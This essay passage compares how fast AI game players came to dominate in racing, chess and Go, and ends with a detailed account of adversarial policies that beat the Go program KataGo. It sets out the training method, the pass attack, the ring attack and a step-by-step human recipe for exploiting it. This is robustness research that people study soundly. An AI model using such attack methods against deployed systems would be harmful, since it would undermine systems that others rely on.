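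A driver can use such habits only while the cars are close together. J. Christian Gerdes, one of the article's referees, observed that once the first version of Sophy got in front, it stayed there. The time-trial margins roughly indicate how soon it could pull away. On Sarthe, Sophy's best lap was 1.8 seconds faster than the human's, or about 13 seconds over the seven-lap race. On Maggiore, the margin was 0.2 seconds, or just over one second over six laps. Human drivers would therefore have many more chances to exploit a tactical flaw on Maggiore, even if the gap in tactical skill were the same.

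Unlike a split-pushing team in Dota 2, a racing driver cannot avoid a stronger opponent and win elsewhere. This makes a faster car harder to exploit, but it can still have weaknesses. In July, for example, a driver could make Sophy give way by coming close to it. Drivers might also block it to help a teammate, or brake early in the hope that it hits them and gets a penalty, although the judges can punish unsporting driving.

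The October result shows that the developers could fix the weaknesses they had found in July, but not how the new version would perform once the same drivers had studied it.

Sophy also had the advantage of knowing the exact positions of nearby cars, including those behind it, and of reacting in under 30 milliseconds, compared with 200 to 250 for professional athletes. When the team retrained it with a 250-millisecond delay, it still achieved a superhuman lap on Maggiore, but that was a solo test. Later work turned to vision-based agents. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) set a standard of beating the fastest human in each scenario, out of more than 130,000 recorded laps. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) extended the approach to races against opponents.

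### Grok 5 and League of Legends

A more demanding test in a team game was due in 2026. On 25 November 2025 Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, play the best human team in League of Legends, another five-a-side game of this type. T1, who had just won their third world championship in a row, replied that they were ready, according to lolnow.gg's *Elon Musk wants Grok 5 to play against the “best human team”* (2025).

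Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) describes two limits that Musk proposed. Grok 5 would see the game only through a camera, with no better than normal human vision, and it would react and click no faster than an average person. The first limit would remove the direct access to game data that helped OpenAI Five, Tencent's system and Sophy. The effect of the second depends on details Musk did not give. For example, a limit on the average click rate would still allow the short bursts of fast, precise control that probably helped AlphaStar beat MaNa.

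Grok 5 was also supposed to learn the game by reading about it and experimenting. A win would therefore be evidence about general-purpose models more than about how far self-play can go with more computing power.

As of early December 2026 there is no report that the match has taken place.

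## Chess and Go: how long dominance took where it came

No chess or Go professional expects to beat a leading program on equal terms in a serious game, except by using one trick that works against Go programs. Programs took 18 years in chess and 19 months in Go to get from their first win over a professional to a clear match win over the best human.

### Chess, 1988 to 2006

Deep Thought, a chess machine that Feng-hsiung Hsu and other graduate students built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen at a tournament in California in November 1988. No computer had beaten a grandmaster in a tournament game before. Larsen had been among the best players in the world around 1970 but was past his peak. A year later Garry Kasparov, the world champion, easily beat the machine 2–0.

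IBM hired the main developers and paid for a successor, Deep Blue. In February 1996 Deep Blue won the first game of a match with Kasparov, who then won three games, drew two and took the match 4–2. IBM returned in May 1997 with a machine about twice as fast and won 3½–2½, then refused a rematch and retired the machine. Over the two matches Kasparov had the better score, 6½ points out of 12. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) does not treat 1997 as the year computers overtook people, because one match win does not imply a higher overall level.

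IBM, like OpenAI 22 years later, stopped just after its most famous victory. Chess programs kept improving anyway, because players bought them to analyse their own games, several small companies competed to sell them, and ordinary processors got faster every year. But these companies took a long time to get past the point IBM had reached. In October 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew 4–4 with the commercial program Deep Fritz. In 2003, six years after Deep Blue's win, Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior and 2–2 with another version of Fritz. Across the three matches, the humans and the programs scored nine points each.

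Computers then pulled ahead quickly. In June 2005 Hydra, a machine with special chess hardware, beat Michael Adams, the world number seven, 5½–½. That November three programs beat three former world champions 8–4 in Bilbao. One of the champions, Ruslan Ponomariov, won a game against Fritz, which seems to be the last time a person beat a leading program at normal tournament speed. In December 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2, winning one game after he overlooked that it could checkmate him on the next move.

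Across these three events the programs scored 17½ points out of 24, or 73 percent. That corresponds to a lead of about 170 Elo points, while a 99 percent score requires a lead of about 800. But people won only one of the 24 games and drew 11. A strong human can often hold a draw in chess, so a program may become almost impossible to beat long before it wins nearly every game. By 2007 the interesting question was how large a head start a grandmaster needed. Rybka, the strongest program of the day, beat grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest 5½–2½ while starting every game a pawn short.

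### Locked pawns

For most of this period, computers played badly in closed positions, where the two sides' pawns block each other and the pieces have little room to move. Good players took advantage of this.

The reason lies in how the programs chose moves. A program tried each legal move, each reply, each answer to the reply and so on to a fixed depth, then scored the final positions with a hand-written formula. The formula counted the pieces and added smaller terms for things like the safety of the king. If a position has b legal moves, looking d half-moves ahead means examining b^d positions. A method called alpha-beta pruning skips lines that a sensible opponent would never allow, and in the best case reduces the number to roughly

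2b^(d/2).

A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so each further half-move still multiplies the work by √35, or about six. Deep Blue examined some 200 million positions a second, nearly 300 times as many as Deep Thought. By this formula, the extra speed was enough to search about three half-moves deeper.

In an open position, a mistake usually loses material within a few moves, and a program that searches 12 half-moves ahead will rarely miss this. In a closed position, a plan may take 15 moves on each side. The program then gives nearly the same score to moving a knight to a useful square and moving it to a useless one, because its search ends before either move has any effect. A person can see which side of the board will eventually open and move pieces there in advance.

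In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish master, bet that no program would beat him within ten years. He won the bet by playing quiet moves and waiting for the program to weaken its own position. Kasparov used a more aggressive version of this approach in the third game of his 2003 match with Fritz. He locked the centre and prepared an advance on one side, while Fritz, which had no target within its search depth, moved its pieces back and forth. Fritz's position was already lost by the time the threat was close enough for its search to find.

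The weakness faded gradually. Levy lost 4–0 to Deep Thought in 1989, so by then a master could no longer exploit it reliably, but Kasparov still could in 2003.

Much of the improvement came from better search. Programmers let their programs abandon a line if one side could skip a turn and still stand well enough, and examine moves that looked unpromising less thoroughly. With these shortcuts, the number of positions to search grows more slowly with each extra half-move. If it grows sixfold each time, a billion positions cover about 12 half-moves, but at 2.5-fold growth they cover about 23, so the search now includes many of the slow plans that used to work.

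Better evaluation helped with plans too long for the search to reach. Before the 1997 match, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin helped IBM's team improve Deep Blue's knowledge of closed positions. In the second game, which was largely closed, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and slowly restricted Kasparov's position until he resigned. Operators of commercial programs also chose openings that tended to keep the board open, which hid the weakness but did not fix it. Much later, neural networks replaced most of the hand-written formulas. They learn which blocked positions are favorable from the results of enormous numbers of games or searches.

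Some of the weakness outlasted the matches of 2005 and 2006. In 2008 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka in an online game with three minutes a side by blocking the whole board and shuffling his pieces. The program was ahead in material by its own count. It gave up pawns to avoid a draw under the rule that ends a game after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and it lost. So chess programs dominated at tournament speed before programmers had completely removed this weakness. More search of the same kind kept shrinking the weakness, so it was not fundamental.

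### AlphaGo, October 2015 to May 2017

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, and nobody had found a good formula for scoring a position, so the methods that worked in chess produced weak Go programs. Before DeepMind's AlphaGo, progress showed mainly in handicap games, where the weaker player puts several stones on the board before the game starts. In 2008 the program MoGo beat a professional with a nine-stone head start, and in 2013 Crazy Stone did so with four.

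In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional without a handicap. But Fan was far below the world's best, and he won two of five faster informal games. Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, studied the games and expected to win his own match against AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1 in March 2016.

With the uniform prior used for the other systems, AlphaGo's four wins in five games give a mean win probability of 0.71 and a 95 percent lower bound of 0.42. This is hardly more evidence than OpenAI Five's two games against OG provide. Anyone who inferred dominance from the Lee match was relying on AlphaGo's rate of improvement since October.

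That inference was correct. Around the turn of 2017, DeepMind entered a new version of AlphaGo in online games under the name Master, and it won all 60 of its games against many of the world's best professionals. This sample, unlike most, was large enough to be informative on its own. The lower bound on Master's win rate is 0.95, and the chance that it would win more than 99 percent of such games is 46 percent. Most of the games allowed less than a minute a move, which favours a machine, but in May 2017 AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0 with three hours for each side. DeepMind then retired it.

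### The blunder in game four

Lee's one win is the only serious game that any public version of AlphaGo lost to a person. Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016) reported it on 13 March. Lee was behind when, at move 78, he placed a stone in a narrow gap between AlphaGo's stones in the middle of the board. Analysts later concluded that the move should not have worked, but AlphaGo answered it wrongly. According to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, the mistake was at move 79, but AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at around 70 percent until about move 87, when the estimate fell sharply.

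AlphaGo could not examine every move, so a policy network first gave each move a prior, an estimate of how likely a strong player was to choose it. The search then repeatedly picked the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average result found so far after move a, P(a) is the move's prior, N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n(a) is the number of times it has tried a, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that look likely or that the search has rarely tried. DeepMind said that the network had given Lee's move a prior of about one in 10,000. For Lee's move to get the same bonus as another untried move with a prior of one in ten, √N would have to be 1,000 times larger, which means a million times as many visits to the position.

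AlphaGo had therefore probably done little useful search on this line when Lee played it. The search had to consider the move once it was on the board, but finding the correct reply required reading a complicated fight, and the networks' estimates of the outcome stayed wrong for several more moves. After its estimated chance of winning collapsed, AlphaGo played a series of pointless moves. Its training had rewarded winning and ignored the margin, which gave it little basis for choosing a sensible move when every move seemed to lose.

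The prior that made AlphaGo miss Lee's move also made it strong, because ignoring most of the 250 legal moves let it search more deeply. Lee lost the fifth game and never got to find out whether he could create such a position again on purpose.

By 2017 the training had improved a great deal, and Master had no comparable collapse in its 60 online games. But it played most opponents only once or twice, so these results show only that it was almost certain to beat a professional the first time they played.

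### Why Go went so much faster

DeepMind's later ratings put the version that beat Fan at 3,144, the one that beat Lee at 3,739 and Master at 4,858, a gain of about 1,700 Elo points in 15 months. According to AI Impacts' figures, chess programs climbed from about 800 in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, an average of 43 points a year. Elo scales from different games are not strictly comparable, and games between programs tend to exaggerate differences. Still, the Go programs improved about thirty times as fast, a gap too large for any plausible correction to remove.

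Chess programs improved about as fast as hardware allowed. A common estimate at the time was that doubling a program's speed added 50 to 70 Elo points. If processors doubled in speed every 18 months, that would add 33 to 47 points a year, close to the actual average. Programmers could also improve the scoring formula, but they had to think of each change, write it and test it over many games.

AlphaGo's developers trained networks instead of writing a formula. The first network learned to predict the moves in some 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs, then improved by playing itself. The developers used the self-play games to train a second network to estimate who was winning. As the system improved, it produced better games to learn from, and the cycle could run day and night. The version that beat Fan used 176 graphics processors during play, the one that beat Lee used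 48 of Google's own AI chips, and Master used four of those chips. Master was by far the strongest of the three, so the improvement must have come mainly from what the networks had learned rather than from more search during play.

Progress in chess was evidently slow because of the method rather than the game. In December 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, a general version of the approach it had used for Go, had started chess from random play and overtaken Stockfish, one of the best programs in the world, after four hours of training. Hand-written programs had taken half a century to make the same progress.

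But generating games during those four hours took 5,000 specialised chips, which few organisations could have supplied. Money and staff mattered in Go as well. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and AlphaGo's first paper had 20 authors, whereas three people formed the core of the Deep Blue project. DeepMind also kept developing AlphaGo for another 14 months after it beat Lee.

Training a strong Go program soon took less computing power. Others copied the published method, and within two years several companies and volunteer groups had their own programs. In January 2019 HanDol, a program from the South Korean games company NHN, played a series of the country's leading professionals. Aju News reports that Shin Jin-seo, then 18, was the fifth to lose, and that he thought it would be hard for his generation to win "even if they work hard". KataGo, which David Wu began as a project to make training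 more efficient, overtook a strong program from Facebook after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Dominance in Go, as in chess, therefore no longer depended on the developer that had won the famous match, whereas in Dota 2 nobody took over from OpenAI.

### Where to start the clock

How long dominance took depends heavily on the starting point. AI Impacts counts from beginner level, which it says chess programs reached in 1957, when a program by Alex Bernstein played at a rating of about 800. It warns that its sources for the early ratings are poor. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, makes the same measurement for Go, finding that programs had passed beginner level by 1987 and taking 2017 as the year they passed the best human.

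| Starting point | Chess, to December 2006 | Go, to May 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner level | 49 years | more than 30 years |
| First serious win over a professional | 18 years (Larsen) | 19 months (Fan) |
| First game won against a player of the very top rank | nearly 11 years (Kasparov, 1996) | 14 months (Lee) |
| First match won against such a player | 9½ years (Kasparov, 1997) | 14 months (Lee) |

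Most of the time in the first row passed before any program could challenge a professional, so it is a poor guide to what follows a famous victory. It does show that the last two rows would be misleading as a measure of total effort. People had worked on Go programs since 1968, and AlphaGo's search descended from the one in MoGo and Crazy Stone.

The last row most closely matches the inference from OpenAI Five's win over OG. In that row, dominance came more than eight years after the one-year deadline in chess and two months after it in Go. If the 60 online wins count as dominance, Go took under ten months, which is within the deadline. Tencent took about as long in Honor of Kings, but AlphaStar still ranked behind dozens of players after a similar time.

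The end points are just as debatable. AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006 because Rybka reached 2,902 that year on a Swedish rating list, while the highest rating any person had achieved was Kasparov's 2,851. A 51-point lead means an expected score of 0.57, so the program was favoured but far from certain to win. By July 2020 the best program on the list had 3,558 and the human record stood at 2,882, for an expected score of 0.98. Fourteen years after overtaking people, then, chess programs had still not reached 99 percent on ratings alone. Drawn games account for part of this. The list also rates programs mostly by their games against each other, so its ratings are only loosely comparable with human ones.

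Grace's date for Go depends on an inference. Ke's defeat in May 2017 does not prove that AlphaGo was the better player, she writes, but in October DeepMind announced a version that had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version could beat Ke more than 11 percent of the time, the new one would beat him more than half the time. This assumes that odds multiply, as they do in Elo's formula, so that if the May version's odds against Ke were 11 to 89, the new version's 89 to 11 advantage over it would make the new version exactly even with Ke. The assumption hardly matters, because the 60 wins already put the May version far above 11 percent.

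### Shin Jin-seo's two stones

In July 2026, nine years after Ke's defeat, Shin beat KataGo, a top Go program, 2–1 in a match in Seoul. Shin was by then the world's top-ranked player, and he had a head start of two stones.

*2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결* (이, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Insight, reports that Shin had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. He received 50 million won for each game and another 50 million for each win, plus a car if he won two. Shin chose the handicap himself. He said that beating AI on equal terms was now impossible, that three stones would probably favour him, and that two seemed worth a try.

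Estimates of the two stones' value range from 17 to about 18½ points. In an ordinary game in Korea, White gets 6½ points for moving second, so Shin's head start was nearly three times as large. KataGo was also not allowed to calculate while he was thinking, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), an account of the second game in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报.

On 17 July Shin resigned the first game. *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026) attributes the heavy defeat to an early move by KataGo that Shin had not expected.

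Two days later Shin opened with a long memorised sequence that settles a large part of the board at once, leaving the stronger side less room to catch up. 정 (2026), in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간 [세계바둑산책⑧]*, a column in a Korean financial newspaper, reports that he had prepared this strategy for more than a month. KataGo regained ground in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing. He won by 4½ points after nearly five hours.

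In the deciding game on 21 July, KataGo began differently, but Shin again avoided fights and collected territory. He attacked on the 80th move, gained a secure lead and won by 11½ points.

Some headlines left out the two-stone handicap, such as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* in September. Readers will take it to mean that the best human is again a match for the best program. The claim to be first is also doubtful, since Kasparov won a match against Deep Blue in 1996. By contrast, the Chinese news site 观察者网 mentions the two stones in the first words of its headline, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

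Subtracting the head start turns both of Shin's wins into losses, by about 13 points in the second game and 6 in the third. This adjustment is rough because both sides would have played differently from an even start. Shin played to protect his lead. KataGo can play sensibly from behind because its training, unlike AlphaGo's, includes predicting the final margin, but it still had to take risks that it would avoid in an even game.

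The match is better evidence about the size of the gap than about who is ahead. If the two sides are about equal with two stones on the board, KataGo is about two stones stronger under these time limits. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely. With a uniform prior, Shin's chance of winning a game at this handicap has a mean of 0.6 and a 90 percent range from 0.25 to 0.90. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course from an online Go school, explains that the organisers intended the stones and extra time to give both sides roughly equal chances.

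Many observers nevertheless expected Shin to lose. 观察者网 relays Korean reports that KataGo had overwhelmed professionals in earlier two-stone games, and that people in the Go world would have counted a single win by Shin as a success. According to an account in game designer Frank Lantz's newsletter, Tencent's Go program FineArt wins about 90 percent of its two-stone games against professionals online, perhaps slightly fewer against the very best. A player with a 10 percent chance in each game would win at least two out of three only about 3 percent of the time.

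Shin may have been lucky, but his playing conditions and his strength are more likely explanations. He had five hours, a large prize and a month to prepare, whereas the online games allow a minute a move and nobody plays them for serious money. He is also better than the typical professional in FineArt's statistics. If preparation and time explain much of his result, handicap results from casual games overstate how far the best humans are behind when they try their hardest. Master's 60 online wins would also overstate the gap, though hardly by enough to change who was stronger.

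An even match would still not be competitive. A head start of 17 or 18 points is very large between professionals, who often win or lose by less than three. Before strong programs existed, players guessed that the best human would need a handicap of about three stones against perfect play. If that guess was right, KataGo's lead over Shin is already most of the gap between him and perfect play. But the guess may equally have been too low, since nobody making it had seen play much better than their own.

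Human players have also been improving, largely by studying with programs like KataGo, while AlphaGo has not changed since DeepMind retired it. No one knows whether Shin could now beat the version that beat Lee. According to 이, someone proposed a game between Shin and AlphaGo when Hassabis visited South Korea in April 2026, but Google turned it down.

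## How weak players beat the strongest Go program

The trick that beats Go programs relies on capturing stones. Stones stay where players put them unless they are captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the whole group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can never fill both. Players call such a group alive, and they call a group dead if it cannot avoid capture. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

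Like AlphaGo, KataGo uses a neural network to rate each possible move and estimate who will win, and a search to look ahead along the most promising moves. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), by KataGo's creator, explains that the program learns only from games against itself. Training adjusts the network to predict which move the search will choose and who will win the game, so the network and the search improve each other.

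### Robots that fall over

Adversarial policies, which are trained only to beat one opponent, first attracted attention in simulated sports. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for games such as sumo wrestling, football penalties, and a game in which a runner has to get past a blocker and cross a line.

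The team froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it. Let T(s, a, b) be the probabilities of what happens next in situation s if the blocker does a and the runner does b. Once the runner's policy π is fixed, the blocker faces

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from π(s).

Only the blocker's action is left to choose, which makes the learning problem much simpler. Training the blocker took 20 million time steps, less than 3 percent of the number used to train the runner.

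The new blocker dropped to the ground in a contorted pose and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The blocker won 86 percent of games, compared with 47 percent for a blocker trained normally.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner. As expected, the runner did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78 percent of games instead of 47. But it won 99 percent of games against the blocker on the ground. Seeing that blocker's pose had evidently made the runner fall. Unusual behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner, because blockers that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1 percent of the time.

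In sumo, a wrestler who falls loses at once, so the attacker could not use the same trick and instead learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of its three targets fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it, but the other two coped better.

These robots were far from expert athletes, and one could reasonably expect a much stronger system to have outgrown such failures.

### Training an opponent for KataGo

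Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested that expectation on KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They chose KataGo because they thought it would be unusually hard to exploit. They could get its network's output for any position, as anyone with a copy can, but did not use the network's weights. Their method had four parts.

1. *Play a frozen KataGo.* The adversary played its training games against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself.

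2. *Learn only from the attacker's moves.* Training on KataGo's moves as well would have taught the adversary to imitate KataGo. The adversary's network started from random weights and was small, needing about a fiftieth of the computation of KataGo's for each position.

3. *Model the victim inside the search.* A normal Go program looks ahead on the assumption that its opponent would choose moves as it does. On KataGo's turns, the adversary's search drew a move from KataGo's own network, so it could plan around mistakes that only KataGo would make. This model left out KataGo's search. Including it would have multiplied the cost by the number of positions KataGo visits per move.

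4. *Raise the difficulty in stages.* A beginner learns little from losing every game to a champion. The adversary therefore started against an early version of KataGo with no search. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later version, and eventually to the strongest network available, with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

### The pass attack

The first weakness found through this training concerned how games end. The adversary secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, scattered a few stones there and passed. KataGo's network rated the game as won, so KataGo passed too, which ended the game.

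Two people would then agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them. But the computer rules that Wang and colleagues used remove stones only if they are provably dead, and count an empty area only if it borders a single colour. The scattered stones therefore kept most of KataGo's territory from counting, while the adversary's corner counted in full. On average, KataGo's network predicted a win by 134 points one move before KataGo lost by 86.

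The adversary won 99.9 percent of its games this way against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo's. Even a crude program that placed stones at random near the edge of the board won 45 percent of its games when KataGo played Black.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a LessWrong thread named after the paper's first version, a commenter objected that KataGo would have won under the rules people use, but later added that the matter was less clear-cut than it had seemed. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo was set up to play the computer rules it lost under, because its training had used variants of them at least as often as any other set and the team had switched off the options that make it play more like a person.

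That answers the objection that the pass attack was unfair, but the attack is still weak evidence of whether people can beat KataGo at Go as they play it. It also mostly failed when KataGo used very little search, winning only 8 percent of games at 16 visits per move, even though the adversary had an exact model of KataGo's search.

Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves were inside its own secure territory. This barely affected its strength, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. They repeated the training process against the patched version and found a weakness unrelated to scoring.

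### One game, move by move

In the new attack, the adversary gets KataGo to build a group in a closed ring, then captures it. In one game that the team analysed in detail, the adversary played White and KataGo played Black, with 1,600 visits per move.

White's opening was poor, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90 percent. At move 20 White began a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group was dead. Elsewhere White stayed close to the edge, which gave Black control of the centre.

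At move 74 White began to use the dead group. Black's stones around it were forming a loop, and White surrounded that loop over more than a hundred moves. Black was so far ahead, and so strong in the area, that it often played elsewhere.

Until White played move 189, Black could have saved the ring with a straightforward move and won by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues think someone who had played for a few months might have found it. Black missed it, and after move 189 it could not prevent the capture. The game lasted another 109 moves, but Black had no chance to recover.

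In such games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

### Why a ring

Wu offered an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post from February 2023. KataGo's network is convolutional, meaning that each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a large group, it has to pass running totals from stone to stone. In a row of stones, the total coming from the east could be

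Rᵢ = ℓᵢ + Rᵢ₊₁,

where ℓᵢ is the number of new liberties at stone i and Rᵢ₊₁ is the total that its eastern neighbour passes on. The sum stops at the last stone, so the answer is correct. A ring has no last stone. If 20 stones in a ring have one liberty each, a total that has passed through 40 layers has gone round twice and stands at 40 instead of 20. The ring then appears to have plenty of liberties when it is nearly out of them.

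A correct method would have to track which liberties it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training put little pressure on the network to learn the harder method. He was more than 70 percent confident that this explanation was roughly right.

There is strong evidence that the ring itself matters. Wu found that KataGo's error often disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the inner group remained surrounded. Wang and colleagues broke the ring in a position from a real game by changing the colour of a single stone. The network's evaluation changed dramatically, even though the best moves and the safety of every group stayed the same.

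Convolution is a less certain cause. A later program with a different type of network was also vulnerable to the ring attack, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website by FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked. The rarity of rings in self-play may therefore matter more than the type of network.

### Ten million visits

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all the games below, and KataGo used its normal version without the patch.

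| KataGo's visits per move | KataGo's estimated strength | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Weak professional | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Far above the best human | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | Higher still | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Higher still | 50 | 72% |

The adversary won 96 percent of its games against the patched version with 4,096 visits. The last two rows are less precise. At ten million visits, the results of 50 games are compatible with a true win rate for the adversary of about 58 to 84 percent. KataGo still lost most of its games at that setting, which requires more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

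More search helped KataGo. Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games it had lost at 1,600 visits, each from the last point where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. The adversary partly compensated by setting deeper traps. Against low-search versions, it captured the ring about six moves after KataGo's last chance to save it, and against the ten-million-visit version, about eight moves after.

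Eight moves do not sound like much for a program that examines ten million positions. But with 200 legal moves per turn, eight moves can go

200⁸ ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁸

different ways, so KataGo depends on its network to choose which of them to examine. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search has little reason to spend its visits on rescuing it. The team also tried a billion visits on five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

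Deeper search gradually reduced chess programs' trouble with locked pawns. It also made the ring attack in Go less reliable, but no practical amount of search stopped it.

### Beaten by a beginner

The adversary's training used at most 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's. An earlier version, trained with under 8 percent as much, won 94 percent of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. Most of the adversary's computation went to running KataGo's search in the later stages of training, since the adversary played only about a million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

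The adversary was a weak Go player. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. The team also ran it on the online server KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. Its search still modelled every opponent as KataGo, which put it at some disadvantage in these games, but the team doubts that a better model would have made much difference.

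Elo's formula gives the adversary an absurdly high rating. Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's rating at 4,500 with only 512 visits, on a scale where the best human then had 3,845. The adversary's 97 percent win rate against KataGo is worth about 600 more points, which would put it above 5,100, although a novice can beat it. The result also fits the gap in the spinning-top argument. Cycles may be rare among strong all-round players, but this one includes a program that is weak against everybody except KataGo.

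### Kellin Pelrine

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned the attack himself. The Financial Times described him as one level below the top amateur ranking. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* gives the method as a recipe:

1. Make a small group with barely enough room to live inside the program's territory.
2. Let the program surround it, and loosely surround the program's stones in turn.
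3. Start filling the liberties of the program's ring, even if the race to capture looks hopeless.
4. Answer only the threats that matter, because the program will often play elsewhere instead of saving the ring.

Without computer help during the games, Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another strong open-source program, each using 100,000 visits per move. He also won 14 of 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by outsiders and the strongest program available there at the time. With a uniform prior, that record gives a mean win probability of 0.88 and a 95 percent lower bound of 0.74. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, he captured the ring even in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

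Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 a nine-stone head start and won again. A top professional with that head start would beat practically anyone. Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone head start to win his 2026 match with KataGo. The two results involve different versions and conditions, so the handicaps can't just be added together, but most of the difference must come from the ring.

The method still takes skill, and according to the LessWrong post, ordinary readers probably couldn't carry it out. The adversary can win with a beginner's general ability, probably because it can use KataGo's network to predict each likely reply, while a person has to judge how long the program will fail to respond to the danger.

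### Does it work on other programs?

Wang and colleagues ran the adversary against two programs it had never trained on. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 percent) against Facebook's ELF OpenGo. A commenter on the LessWrong post took this to mean that the problem was specific to KataGo.

Tony Wang replied that even 3.5 percent is far too high for such a weak player. Someone who scored 3.5 percent against the world's best human would be rated about 3,245, among the top 250 in the world, and these programs are stronger than any human. The adversary won those games by capturing rings, even though its search was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of those of the programs it was playing. The commenter withdrew the objection.

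Wang's reply is convincing, because the low win rates measure how well an attack designed for KataGo works on other programs, not how serious those programs' own weakness is. Pelrine, who could adjust his play, won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Wu tried test positions on Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged rings. Other players have since used the attack to beat ELF, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

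Timbers and colleagues, whose measure of exploitability appeared in the opening section, separately trained an attacker against a DeepMind Go program from the same family. The attacker won 90 percent of games when the program used no search and 65 percent when it searched with 800 visits. The program may have been slightly weaker than the best humans.

### Is it fair to attack a frozen program?

A human champion who lost a game to a ring would watch for the next one. KataGo played the same way in every game, and the adversary could practise against it a million times. One participant in the LessWrong discussion compared this to querying a simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times, and doubted that a win prepared this way would really be the human player's own. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* similarly joked that people have no chance by themselves but may win by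 obeying a machine.

The post's author answered that chess players already prepare with computers, and nobody credits the computer with their wins. Pelrine could not memorise replies to every possible game, so he had to learn a general idea and apply it to new positions, as he would with advice from a human coach.

Gleave and colleagues defend freezing the target by pointing out that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a policy and then freeze it, because further learning could introduce new faults. People who play a Go program online also face a fixed network.

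A dominant system has to keep winning after opponents have studied it, and practising against a copy is one way to study it. A frozen program that loses to an amateur is therefore not dominant, however the amateur prepared. The objection does have some force if the question is who understands Go better, because a contest in which only one side can learn is a poor test of that, and KataGo clearly knows far more about the game than Pelrine.

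The objection is stronger if the developer counts as part of the system. Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022, and the original adversary soon stopped winning, though the team could train a new one.

### What "superhuman" still means

Whether these programs are superhuman depends on what the word means. KataGo is near-certain to beat any professional who plays normally and without a head start. Professionals also study with it, which they would be unlikely to do if its judgement were generally unreliable. Gleave told Scientific American that he had struggled with the question and that the team now qualified "superhuman" with "typically".

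That is a reasonable compromise for ordinary play, where rings rarely come up, but it is less useful for predicting a match, because an opponent who knows the attack can create one in nearly every game. The LessWrong post's title goes too far in the other direction if it suggests that strong humans have caught up, since they still lose without the one method that works.

### Three years in public

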